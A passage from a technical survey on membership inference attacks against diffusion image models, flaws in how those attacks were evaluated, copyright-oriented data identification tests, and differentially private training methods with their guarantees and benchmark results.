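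DistillMD instead trains a third model, the student, which the developer can release. For each record, the student learns to imitate the noise prediction of the model that did not train on it:

loss = ‖f_other(xₜ, t) − f_student(xₜ, t)‖²

The real noise does not appear in this loss, so the loss does not directly train the student to predict that noise better for training records than for new ones. Information about a record can still reach the student indirectly, because the model trained on that record supplies the targets for the other half of the data. DistillMD also requires training three models, two of them on only half the data. For text-to-image models, Tran and colleagues found that splitting the data was not enough to stop attacks that use captions, so they also vary the captions during training.

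Guo, Han and Wu (2026), in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing*, avoid the extra models by controlling which records the network trains on at each noise level. They divide the training set into groups and use a preliminary training run to estimate how strongly the model memorizes each group at each level. In the main run, they leave out the combinations of group and noise level with the highest risk. The network still trains on other groups at those levels, so it learns to denoise at every level. This is more selective than Dodson and colleagues' method, which skips a range of noise levels for the whole dataset.

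None of these methods comes with a formal guarantee, so the evidence for them depends on which attacks researchers try. Lian and colleagues found that another defence, which monitors memorization during fine-tuning and adjusts the training in response, worked far better against one attack than another. On MS-COCO, it reduced SecMI's AUC from 89.4% to 51.2%, close to chance, and its true-positive rate at 1% FPR from 16.8% to 1.9%. Against the same model, their own attack through the initial noise still had an AUC of 86.7%, down from 90.5%, and found 17.9% of members, down from 21.8%.

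## Whether membership tests work on large pretrained models

Artists and picture agencies have sued the developers of image generators for using their work without permission. Getty Images, for example, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. If a model never outputs a recognizable copy of a picture, the owner has little evidence that the model trained on it, so a reliable membership test would be valuable.

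In early tests on large models, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data Forensics in Diffusion Models*, reported an AUC above 70% on Stable Diffusion and found more than 24% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Duan and colleagues reported an AUC of 70.1% for SecMI, and the PIA paper reported 73.9%. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, argue that such success comes from two flaws in how researchers tested the attacks.

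### Repeated training and mismatched non-members

One flaw is that the test models are over-trained. A typical CIFAR-10 test model passes over its 25,000 training images hundreds or thousands of times, and each pass lowers its error on those images a little further. According to Liang and You, Stable Diffusion 1.5 made only about one pass over some 600 million images. A typical image was therefore used in about one weight update, and the effect on its loss may be smaller than the variation from one draw of noise to the next. Heavily duplicated images are an exception, since the model trains on them many times even in a single pass.

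The other flaw is distribution shift, where members and non-members come from different sources. The tests of SecMI and PIA on Stable Diffusion took members from LAION, the web collection the model was trained on, and non-members from MS-COCO. LAION is full of product shots, logos and posters, while MS-COCO consists of photographs of everyday scenes. Liang and You trained an ordinary image classifier to tell the two collections apart. Without any access to Stable Diffusion, it labelled 90% of new LAION pictures and 12% of new MS-COCO pictures as members. An attack can therefore succeed on such data by detecting the kind of picture, and it would then wrongly label web images that resemble LAION's as members even if the model never trained on them.

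### The CopyMark benchmark

Liang and You's benchmark, CopyMark, has five setups. Two reproduce earlier tests, including their flaws. The other three use models trained for a single pass over their data, and their members and non-members are more alike than in the earlier tests. CommonCanvas-XL was trained on about 2.5 million openly licensed images, and Kohaku-XL is a version of SDXL fine-tuned on 5.2 million comic images. The table gives each attack's AUC and, in brackets, its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. PFAMI compares an image's loss with the losses of cropped versions of it.

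| Model | Members | Non-members | Flaw | SecMI | PIA | PFAMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | CelebA-HQ | FFHQ | Over-training and shift | 61.3% (7.3%) | 62.5% (2.3%) | 91.7% (49.9%) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION | MS-COCO | Shift | 69.9% (28.9%) | 76.2% (31.2%) | 58.7% (21.2%) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION | LAION | None intended | 52.3% (1.3%) | 53.5% (1.3%) | 51.0% (1.6%) |
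| CommonCanvas-XL | CommonCatalog | MS-COCO | Some shift | 50.0% (0.9%) | 51.8% (1.2%) | 50.3% (1.2%) |
| Kohaku-XL | HakuBooru | HakuBooru | None intended | 50.1% (1.2%) | 50.5% (0.8%) | 49.8% (1.0%) |

The two Stable Diffusion rows use the same model and attacks. Replacing the MS-COCO photographs with other LAION images reduced PIA's true-positive rate from 31.2% to 1.3%, barely above guessing. Liang and You call the shift in the CommonCanvas-XL setup minor, though their image classifier labelled 88% of members and only 16% of non-members as members. The three attacks still scored at chance in that setup, so a shift does not help every attack.

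CopyMark also includes a blind test. The attacker sets the threshold on 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members, then applies it unchanged to a second sample of the same size. This made little difference to the results of the three attacks in the table, but GSA, a white-box attack that trains a classifier on the model's gradients, did much worse on the second sample. GSA classified the images it had trained on perfectly. On new images from the two setups that were not deliberately flawed, it identified 55% to 70% of members but also mislabeled 27% to 43% of non-members as members.

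Liang and You did not test Zhu and colleagues' attack, so their results do not explain its high score. But none of the loss-based attacks in their corrected setups comes close to finding 24% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Scores that use the caption

One reply is that the older attacks ignore the most useful information. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference on Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Conditional Likelihood Discrepancy*, argue that a text-to-image model overfits to the link between an image and its caption more than to the image itself. Their attack, CLiD, measures how much the caption helps the denoiser:

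score = average of ‖z − f(xₜ, t, c′)‖² − ‖z − f(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Here c is the full caption and c′ is a shortened or empty one. A large gap suggests that the model learned this image together with this caption. CLiD combines the gap with the ordinary loss.

Zhai and colleagues warn that over-training, with too many steps per image, leads to "hallucination success". They tested models fine-tuned with fewer steps, as well as a pretrained model. However, *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took the non-members for the pretrained model from MS-COCO. MS-COCO differs from LAION in its captions as well as its pictures, which is a particular problem for a score based on captions.

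Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, retested CLiD alongside their own attack, LoFIT. LoFIT starts from the denoiser's prediction with the real caption and moves it slightly toward the prediction with another caption. If r is the error of the original prediction and δ is the difference between the two predictions, the score is the average of

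⟨r, δ⟩ / ‖δ‖

which is half the rate at which the squared error starts to change. A negative value means that moving toward the other caption's prediction would reduce the error. Members should leave less room for such improvement, because training has already reduced the error for their own captions.

The next table compares fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the pretrained Stable Diffusion 1.5. The pretrained test uses LAION images for both members and non-members, and adds a correction for how well captions fit their images. SD-MIA is Qi and colleagues' attack.

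| Attack | AUC, fine-tuned on Flickr30k | AUC, fine-tuned on MS-COCO | AUC, pretrained | TPR at 5% FPR, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.7% | 7.2% |
| SecMI | 55.1% | 56.2% | 51.2% | 6.3% |
| PIA | 50.7% | 50.3% | 52.1% | 7.2% |
| PFAMI | 65.9% | 71.5% | 51.6% | 6.6% |
| CLiD | 71.8% | 74.5% | 55.7% | 7.5% |
| SD-MIA | 51.9% | 51.7% | 57.1% | 11.2% |
| LoFIT | 93.5% | 95.4% | 60.2% | 10.1% |

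CLiD gives some information about fine-tuning data but little about pretraining data. Even the 55.7% overstates its performance, because Cha and colleagues chose its settings knowing which samples were members.

LoFIT is much stronger on the fine-tuned models, which were trained on each image about 32 times for Flickr30k and 102 times for MS-COCO. Repetition also made a difference within one training run. Between 20,000 and 40,000 steps on Flickr30k, the share of members that LoFIT found at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 35% to 88%. Pang and Wang (2023), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, likewise reached an AUC of 95% on fine-tuned models, using only generated images. Membership tests can therefore work well on a model fine-tuned on a small collection, even when they fail on the model it came from.

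### A mismatch hidden in the captions

Qi and colleagues designed SD-MIA for services that return only finished images. The attacker asks a language model to reword the candidate image's caption, change its style or alter its subject, then generates images from each version and measures how closely they resemble the candidate. They reason that if the diffusion model was trained on the candidate, slightly changed captions should still produce similar images. They reported an AUC of about 66% on Stable Diffusion 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5.

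Qi and colleagues made a serious attempt to avoid both flaws. They tested pretrained models on images from LAION-mi, a benchmark introduced in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023), which draws both members and non-members from LAION. CopyMark's corrected Stable Diffusion setup takes its non-members from the same source. As a check, Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate members from non-members by their CLIP embeddings, and it was right only 53.3% of the time.

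That check misses a difference in how well the captions fit the images. Cha and colleagues measured this fit with CLIP and found it better on average for members. Using the fit alone as a membership score, without querying Stable Diffusion, gave an AUC of 66.8%, about the same as SD-MIA's. When they selected non-members whose captions fitted as well as the members', this AUC fell to 50.3%, and SD-MIA's fell from 61.1% to 57.1%.

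SD-MIA also separated the non-members that Cha and colleagues kept from those they discarded, with an AUC of 63.5%, although the model had trained on neither group. Its score therefore responds to something other than membership. Oddly, SD-MIA was also near chance on the fine-tuned models, where memorization is strongest. Cha and colleagues matched members and non-members only on caption fit, so other differences may remain, and even LoFIT's 60.2% may partly reflect them.

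The evidence on newer models is weaker still. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 and three closed systems (DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0), Qi and colleagues compared LAION images with Flickr photographs published after January 1, 2025. The two groups differ in source and date, although Qi and colleagues filtered them to make their embeddings similar. The LAION images are also only presumed to be members, since the developers of the closed systems have not published their training data.

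The results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 suggest that the filtering was not enough. SD-MIA had an AUC of 66.9%, but SecMI had an AUC of 34.7%, far below chance. Reversing SecMI's predictions would give 65.3%, almost as high as SD-MIA's AUC. Training on an image should not make the denoiser worse at predicting its noise, so the most likely explanation is that the Flickr photographs are easier to denoise.

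### Pooling many images from one owner

An agency or an artist usually wants to know whether a developer used a whole collection, and many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose that the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that the images are independent. Averaging the scores of L images then gives

AUC for L images = Φ(√L · Φ⁻¹(AUC for one image))

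where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 30 images, an AUC of 57% rises to about 83%, and one of 66% rises to about 99%. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' report of an AUC above 95% for sets of 30 images.

Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024), in *CDI*, turn this idea into a statistical test called copyrighted data identification. The owner supplies published images that the developer may have used and unpublished images of the same kind. The test then has four steps:

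1. Split both sets into two parts.
2. Compute several membership scores for every image, including the loss, SecMI and PIA.
3. Use one part of each set to train a scoring model that combines these scores and separates published from unpublished images.
4. Apply the scoring model to the remaining images and use a t-test to check whether the published ones score significantly higher.

Dubiński and colleagues tested eight models trained on ImageNet or COCO. On single images, the best existing attack, PIA, identified an average of 2.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. CDI, which pools evidence across images, could detect that a collection had been used in training with more than 99% confidence from as few as 70 images. They report that CDI gave no false positives and still worked when the developer had used only part of the collection.

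These experiments avoid the obvious form of distribution shift because members and non-members came from the same datasets. They may not avoid over-training, since developers normally make many passes over datasets the size of ImageNet (1.3 million training images) and the COCO set (80,000). The results therefore do not show that 70 images would be enough for a model that saw each picture once.

Distribution shift could also return when an owner uses the test. CDI assumes that the published and unpublished images come from the same distribution, but an artist may publish the best work and hold back sketches, rejected versions or newer pieces. The scoring model could learn that difference, and the t-test would then be significant even if the tested model was not trained on the collection. Pooling makes this worse because it amplifies a small mismatch as much as it amplifies a small membership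 signal. By the formula above, the difference in caption fit between members and non-members in LAION-mi would alone give an AUC of 99% for sets of 30 images.

One safeguard is to run the same test on models that certainly did not train on the collection. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Membership is Ownership*, use this control for the related problem of proving that someone has stolen a model. The owner keeps part of the training data secret, and the suspect model must show much stronger signs of having trained on it than independent reference models do. An artist could make the same comparison if suitable reference models exist.

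A positive CDI result applies to the collection as a whole and does not identify which of its images the developer used. The research centre CISPA went further than this in a 2025 press release about the method, saying it can prove whether a model trained on specific images.

### What a test can prove about one image

For a pretrained model, a positive result on one image is weak evidence of membership. At a 5% false-positive rate, LoFIT flags 10.1% of members, so it flags a member about twice as often as a non-member. If half of the candidates are members, about two thirds of the flagged images are members. If one candidate in 100 is a member, about one in 50 flagged images is a member.

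Even these figures depend on having the right non-members for comparison. For a drawing that has been on the web since 2015, those would be similar drawings that were available to the developer but left out of training. An outsider can rarely find such a set. If copies of the drawing appear on many sites, a correct positive result may show that the model trained on one of them, but not where the developer got it.

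Liang and You also argue that proving copying in a copyright case requires showing substantial similarity between the defendant's work and the plaintiff's, whereas a membership test gives only a yes or a no. A near-exact copy of a distinctive picture, extracted from the model, is much better evidence of both membership and similarity. Membership tests can work better on fine-tuned models. On a version of SDXL fine-tuned on Flickr30k, LoFIT found 72% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, so a positive result there multiplies the odds of membership by about 72, as long as the comparison images are suitable.

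An image may still be extractable when a membership test comes back negative. SecMI, PIA and PFAMI perform near chance on Stable Diffusion 1.5, yet Mei and colleagues extracted training images from the same model. An AUC averages over thousands of mostly unmemorized images, so it can stay near 50% even when a model reproduces a few of them almost exactly.

Stronger attacks may also exist. LiRA, which performed well on CIFAR-10, requires many shadow models, and Dubiński and colleagues put the cost of training Stable Diffusion once at $600,000. Most researchers could not afford the attack, but a large company or a government could.

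## Training with differential privacy

Differentially private training limits every attack in advance. The parameter ε sets how strict the limit is, and published work on private image models mostly uses values from 1 to 10.

### Limits on membership inference

For an attack on one record, the TPR is the probability that training with the record produces a model for which the attacker answers "member". The FPR is the same probability for training without the record. As Do and Alabi show, the limit on the TPR therefore follows directly from the definition of differential privacy:

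TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

A companion bound comes from the models for which the attacker answers "non-member". Applying the definition to them with the two training sets swapped gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to

1 − TPR ≥ e^(−ε) · (1 − FPR − δ)

The left side is the share of members that the attack misses. Both bounds hold even for an attacker who has the model's weights.

At 1% FPR, the TPR is at most about 2.7% for ε = 1 and 55% for ε = 4. This limit reaches 100% at about ε = 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, and above that it no longer restricts the attack. The bound on missed members still applies, but at ε = 10 it guarantees only that the attack misses about one member in 22,000.

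These figures make an ε of 10 look worthless, but they overstate what standard private training can leak. Its noise is Gaussian, and Wang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *dp-promise*, describe it with Gaussian differential privacy, which compares the attacker's task to telling apart two normal distributions whose means differ by μ. The cap is then

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. With δ at 0.00001, an ε of 1 corresponds to a μ of about 0.27 and an ε of 10 to a μ of about 2. At 1% FPR, the caps are 2.0% and 37%. An attack that reached 37% would still be a serious leak, since a positive result would multiply the odds of membership by 37.

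The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If a training set contains k copies of an image, the guarantee for that image weakens from ε to kε, because removing every copy takes k steps. Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates. For such an image, an ε of 1 per record would become at least 100, which gives practically no protection. The guarantee weakens in the same way for a person who appears in many photographs.

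### Limits on reconstruction

Differential privacy also limits how well an attacker can reconstruct a record. Borja Balle and colleagues studied an informed adversary, who knows every training record except one and tries to reconstruct the missing one from the model. Let κ be the attacker's best chance of guessing the record to within some chosen distance without the model. If the developer had trained the model without the record, the model would not help, so the attack would succeed with a probability of at most κ. Including the record can raise the probability of any outcome only by a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Therefore,

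probability of reconstruction ≤ e^ε · κ + δ

If κ is one in a million, an ε of 10 caps the attacker's chance at about 2.2%. A value of ε that barely limits membership inference can still leave an attacker little chance of recovering a record that is hard to guess.

Nobody knows κ for a real photograph. Faces resemble one another, as do medical scans, and an attacker may have other pictures of the same person. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* tests the effect of prior knowledge with a reconstruction attack that uses a diffusion model to represent what images look like. This knowledge strongly affected the attack's success, and existing reconstruction bounds did not model the resulting risk well.

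### Releasing the model and its samples

Anything computed from a differentially private model without further access to the training data has the same guarantee as the model. The developer can therefore publish the weights or any number of samples without increasing ε. By contrast, a guarantee that comes only from the randomness of sampling generally weakens as the developer releases more samples.

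Developers can break the guarantee by consulting the private data again after training. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compares 12 methods for private image synthesis, found that the evaluations of five of them did this. To measure how useful the synthetic images were, researchers trained classifiers on them and picked the one with the highest accuracy on sensitive test images. This also inflates the reported accuracy. *DPImageBench* instead uses a separate validation set and adds noise to each classifier's number of correct answers before choosing one.

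### How DP-SGD works

The standard way to train a private model is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Each training step works as follows:

1. Form a batch by including each record independently with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C.
4. Add up the gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation νC to every entry of the sum.
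5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.

Clipping ensures that one record can change the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. Random batches help further because most steps do not use a given record at all. The privacy loss accumulates over training, and Wang and colleagues approximate the total after T steps as

μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/ν²) − 1))

One of their experiments used 60,000 training images, 50 passes over the data, and about 4,096 images per batch. With these settings, this formula gives a required noise multiplier ν of about 1.1 for an ε of 10 and about 7 for an ε of 1.

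This noise makes large networks harder to train. Each weight receives its own noise, so the noise vector for a network with p weights has a length of about νC√p. With 35 million weights and a ν of 1.1, that is about 6,500C. The sum of 4,096 clipped gradients is at most 4,096C long, and reaches that length only if they all point the same way. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new direction at each step and partly cancels out. A larger batch also strengthens the signal without adding noise.

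Diffusion training makes the problem worse. The loss depends on a random noise level and noise vector, so gradients vary widely even for a single image, and clipping discards part of the useful signal. Diffusion models also need many training steps, each of which uses some of the privacy budget.

In 2023, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues tried DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 as a defence against extraction. Training consistently diverged, even with ε around 50, and either clipping or noise alone was enough to make it fail.

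### Private training from scratch

Dockhorn and colleagues made private diffusion training workable with noise multiplicity, a technique in their DPDM method. For each record, the method draws K noise levels and noise vectors, averages the K gradients, and then clips the average. The average varies less than a single gradient, so clipping destroys less information. The privacy guarantee is unchanged because each record still contributes a vector no longer than the clipping bound C, but the method requires K times as many network evaluations.

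DPDM generates good images of handwritten digits but poor photographs. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, its FID was 92.8 at ε = 10 and 128.4 at ε = 1, compared with about 3 for ordinary diffusion models.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Easy to Hard++*, improve on this by teaching the model simple features before it trains on the private images themselves. Their method, FETA-Pro, has three stages:

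1. It averages batches of private images, adds noise to the averages and trains the diffusion model on these blurry pictures.
2. It computes a noisy summary of the images' frequency content, which captures edges and texture. A small GAN learns to produce images that match this summary, and the diffusion model trains on them.
3. It trains the diffusion model on the private images with DP-SGD.

Each stage uses part of the privacy budget, with most of it reserved for DP-SGD. FETA-Pro reduced the FID on CIFAR-10 to 69.0 at ε = 10, but a classifier trained on its images correctly classified only 47% of real images, compared with about 93% for a classifier trained on the real data. Training even a network with only 3.8 million parameters took over 20 hours and 96 GB of graphics memory.

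### Private fine-tuning of public models

Most of the better results come from models pretrained on public data without privacy protection and then fine-tuned on the private data with DP-SGD. Fine-tuning needs fewer steps than training from scratch, so it uses less of the privacy budget. Wang and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Their reimplementation of a method by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues had an FID of 19.8 at ε = 10 and 26.5 at ε = 1.

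Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion privately is harder because of its size. *DP-SAPF* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an existing method, which trains small LoRA layers throughout the attention part of the network, failed on CIFAR-10, with an FID of 384.3 at ε = 10. Leaving out the middle block of the network reduced the FID to 31.3, because the gradients there were too small relative to the noise.

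DP-SAPF automatically selects which weight matrices in the attention layers to fine-tune. It computes each matrix's gradients on the private images, clips them and adds noise, then fine-tunes only the matrices with the largest noisy gradients. The selection uses 0.17% of the privacy budget at ε = 10.

The next table compares some of the 2026 results. Each cell gives the FID and, in brackets, the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained only on synthetic images. Private Evolution generates images with a public model instead of training one. It makes a noisy selection of the images closest to the private ones, then repeats the process with variations of the selected images. Camelyon contains microscope images of tissue with or without tumour cells, and OCTMNIST contains retinal scans in four classes.

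| Method | Public model | Private dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FETA-Pro | None | CIFAR-10 | 120.4 (37.9%) | 69.0 (47.0%) |
| FETA-Pro | None | CelebA | 48.0 (90.0%) | 20.0 (95.2%) |
| FETA-Pro | None | Camelyon | 31.0 (84.0%) | 20.3 (84.3%) |
| Private Evolution | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CIFAR-10 | 16.4 (67.5%) | 10.9 (66.9%) |
| DP-SAPF | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CIFAR-10 | 32.1 (73.1%) | 26.6 (74.6%) |
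| DP-SAPF | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CelebA | 25.0 (84.2%) | 23.6 (90.2%) |
| DP-SAPF | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Camelyon | 139.0 (72.5%) | 145.0 (79.9%) |
| DP-SAPF | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | OCTMNIST | 85.4 (44.6%) | 77.9 (46.2%) |

Stable Diffusion helps a lot on CIFAR-10, which contains everyday objects, but much less on medical images. On Camelyon, DP-SAPF did worse than FETA-Pro, which used no public data. The comparison may not be entirely fair, since DP-SAPF works with full-size images and many earlier methods shrink them. On retinal scans, DP-SAPF's classifier accuracy was below 50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

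The collapse of the earlier LoRA method also seems to depend on the setup. DPImageBench (Gong et al.) had reported 77.2% accuracy for the same method on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, better than DP-SAPF's 74.6%.

### Counting the model's own noise

Wang and colleagues' method, dp-promise, counts the noise that diffusion training already adds to images toward the privacy guarantee. It splits training at a diffusion step S, typically around 900 out of 1,000. For steps below S, it uses DP-SGD. For steps from S upward, where an image is almost pure noise, it trains normally, without clipping the gradients or adding noise to them.

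Their argument treats the noisy image as a private release. With pixel values between −1 and 1, two images with d pixel values differ by a distance of at most 2√d. The noising formula shrinks this difference by √ᾱₜ and adds noise of size √(1 − ᾱₜ), so releasing the noisy image satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with

μ = 2√(d · ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ))

For CIFAR-10 at step 900, μ is about 2 for each release, and random batches reduce the effect on the total.

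Gong and colleagues conclude in DPImageBench that dp-promise does not strictly satisfy differential privacy, because its training loss, ‖z − f(xₜ, t)‖², contains the noise z as well as the noisy image xₜ. Anyone who knows both can subtract the noise and recover the original image exactly, so a privacy guarantee for xₜ alone does not extend to a gradient computed from both. A valid version would have to compute the loss from noisy images alone, as Shah and colleagues' Ambient method does at high noise levels.

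On CIFAR-10, dp-promise had an FID of 17.9 at a stated ε of 10 and 21.8 at a stated ε of 1, slightly better than ordinary private fine-tuning. However, those values of ε lack a valid proof. Removing the part of training that doesn't use DP-SGD also raised the FID at ε = 10 only from 2.3 to 2.5 on MNIST's handwritten digits and from 6.5 to 6.8 on Fashion-MNIST's images of clothing.

### When the public data are sensitive too

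Private fine-tuning protects only the images used for fine-tuning. Gong and colleagues cite an objection by Tramèr and colleagues that public datasets can contain private information. The language model GPT-2, for example, memorized a man's phone number from public web pages. Similarly, Stable Diffusion can reproduce the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz from its pretraining data, and private fine-tuning does not guarantee that it will stop.

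DPImageBench excludes LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, from its public datasets because of privacy and copyright concerns. DP-SAPF nevertheless starts from Stable Diffusion and models derived from it. One of the derived models is a version of Realistic Vision, which still reproduced LAION images in Webster's tests.

The public data may also include some of the supposedly private images. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, many of which are probably on the web. If a model was pretrained on such an image without protection, private fine-tuning cannot protect that image afterward, and the measured image quality may be better than a hospital could expect for scans that have never been public. Gong and colleagues acknowledge a possible overlap and compare all methods on the same base models. This makes the comparison fairer but does not restore the privacy guarantee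 for the overlapping images. Pretraining on a carefully chosen dataset would be safer, but they consider it slow and resource-intensive.

### Attacks on privately trained models

Do and Alabi tested their attack, DIME, and four earlier ones on models trained with DP-SGD on 1,000 CelebA images. No person appeared in both the member and non-member sets. On a model trained without differential privacy, DIME had an AUC of 86.9% and found 22.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. With ε at 1, 4 or 10, every attack had an AUC between 48% and 53%, and none found more than 1.8% of members.

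This is far below the theoretical cap of 37% at ε = 10. One reason is that the cap allows for the most exposed record and an attacker who knows all the others, while the experiment measured average success for an attacker who knew much less. Another possible reason is that the private models learned very little, because 1,000 images give DP-SGD only a weak signal. A model that produces only noise would also resist every attack, and Do and Alabi do not report the quality of the generated images for this experiment.

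Attacks can also reveal errors in a private training program. If an attack reliably exceeds the cap implied by the claimed ε, that ε must be wrong. DPImageBench did not include such tests because most existing ones were designed for classifiers, and it calls for more work on tests for image synthesis.

### Private GANs and private diffusion models

Two models with the same ε can leak different amounts, because ε is only an upper limit on leakage. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues, 2025) compared GANs and diffusion models on MNIST, using 20 shadow models for each attack. The table shows results for an adaptive GAN, which adjusts how often its discriminator trains, and for a DPDM-style diffusion model. The comparison without differential privacy uses an ordinary GAN instead of the adaptive one.

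| ε | AUC, GAN | AUC, diffusion | FID, GAN | FID, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 74% | 75% | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 51% | 60% | 18.6 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 49% | 55% | 34.1 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 48% | 52% | 73.2 | 72.9 |

The diffusion models leaked more than the GANs at every ε, although at ε = 1 the attack was close to chance. Better image quality does not explain the whole gap, since the two models had similar FIDs at ε = 5 and ε = 1. The gap may partly reflect a weaker attack on GANs. Sebag and colleagues applied a likelihood ratio test to the diffusion model's denoising loss, but for the GAN they trained a classifier on the discriminator's output. A developer could block the GAN attack by releasing the generator and keeping the discriminator secret.

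Sebag and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on stability, which is how much a model's loss can change when one record is removed from the training set. They bound an attacker's advantage (the TPR minus the FPR) by a multiple of this change. They then bound the change for models trained with DP-SGD and find a larger bound for diffusion models, which give low noise levels a high weight in the loss and usually train for more steps.

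The argument does not show that diffusion models leak more, because leakage can be equal or lower even when the upper bound is higher. The proof of the bound also has a gap, because it assumes that two training runs, one with the record and one without, make identical updates whenever the batch does not contain the record. That is true only until the record first appears in a batch. After that, the two networks have different weights, so the same batch gives them different gradients and the difference between their weights can grow.

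Another step, which links the attack's score to the training loss, works only if the change in error has the same sign at every noise level. The bound also does not depend on the amount of privacy noise, because the proof gives both runs the same noise. The bound therefore cannot explain why leakage falls as ε decreases. The experiment is still evidence of a gap on MNIST, but the cause is unknown.

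### The statistical cost of privacy

Poor image quality might be a weakness of DP-SGD or an unavoidable consequence of privacy. *Diffusion Generative Models meet Differential Privacy* (Huang and Tang) gives the first error analysis of diffusion models trained with DP-SGD, based on how quickly DP-SGD approaches the best possible solution. *Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models* (Gao, Hung and colleagues, 2026) examines how well any private method could do.

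They study the score, the gradient of the log density, which a diffusion model has to learn in order to denoise. For n records with d dimensions, they construct a private estimator whose average squared error, apart from logarithmic factors, is at most of order

max( n^(−2γ/(d + 2γ + 2)), (nε)^(−2γ/(d + γ + 1)) )

where γ measures the smoothness of the score. The term without ε is the error that remains even without privacy, because the data are limited. The term with ε is the cost of privacy. Gao and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no private method can do much better on every distribution in the class they consider.

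When γ = 1, the two terms become n^(−2/(d+4)) and (nε)^(−2/(d+2)). Privacy adds little to the error as long as ε is at least about n^(−2/(d+4)). For a million records with two dimensions, this threshold is 0.01, so even very strong privacy adds little error. With 20 dimensions, the threshold is about 0.3.

The number of dimensions soon becomes the larger problem, with or without privacy. Where privacy accounts for most of the error, halving the error takes about 4 times as many records in two dimensions but about 2,000 times as many in 20. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, at which both the private and non-private rates are too slow to be useful. Diffusion models can learn from real images only because images have far more structure than the theorem assumes. The results therefore do not show how much better private image models could become.

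Gao and colleagues also use their estimator to build a private diffusion model. They release a private estimate of the score and a private histogram of the data once, then compute the score at every noise level from these two releases. The privacy loss is therefore the same however many denoising steps the model has. They tested the method on artificial data and on NHANES, a US health survey, but not on images.

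## What released samples reveal when training was not private

An owner of sensitive data may prefer to train a diffusion model without DP-SGD, keep the model secret and publish only its samples. Samples reveal no more than the weights do, since anyone with the weights can generate them. Sampling is also random, so a single record may change the distribution of the samples only slightly. Several papers try to derive a privacy guarantee from this observation.

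### Publishing a few real records

A scheme can satisfy differential privacy with a small δ and still expose somebody's complete record every time it runs. For example, a hospital with s patient records could pick m of them at random and publish them unaltered. Adding one patient to the dataset affects what is published only if the hospital picks that patient, which has a probability of about m/s. The scheme therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = m/s, as Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022) point out in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*. With 100,000 records and one published, δ is 0.00001, a common setting in work on private image models.

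The scheme passes because the guarantee is allowed to fail completely with probability δ. If each of s people faces a risk of δ, the expected number of people exposed can be as high as s · δ, which here equals m. To rule out schemes of this kind, δ has to be far below 1/s. At δ = 1/(100s), such a scheme could expose somebody at most about once in 100 runs.

A method with δ close to 1/s does not necessarily expose anyone. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, so when its privacy loss exceeds ε, the excess is usually small. But the hospital's scheme can have the same ε and δ as DP-SGD, so δ must be very small if a proof establishes only those two values.

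### Samples from a GAN

Lin and colleagues asked whether samples from an ordinary GAN are any safer. A GAN's discriminator can compare two sets of images by its average output on each. If its outputs lie between −Δ and Δ, replacing one of s training records changes its average over the training set by at most 2Δ/s. A generator that closely matches its training data by this measure must therefore produce nearly the same distribution after the replacement.

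A short calculation turns this closeness into a value of δ. Let p and q be the probability densities of the released output with and without the record, and let

J = ∫ (p − q) · log(p/q)

J is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, summed over both directions. Its integrand is never negative. Wherever p exceeds e^ε · q, the difference p − q is at least (1 − e^(−ε)) · p and the logarithm is at least ε. The total probability of such outputs is therefore at most J / (ε(1 − e^(−ε))), which can serve as δ. Divergences of independent samples add up, so J for m samples is m times J for one.

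For m samples from a GAN trained on s records, Lin and colleagues obtain a δ of order

(m/s) / (ε(1 − e^(−ε)))

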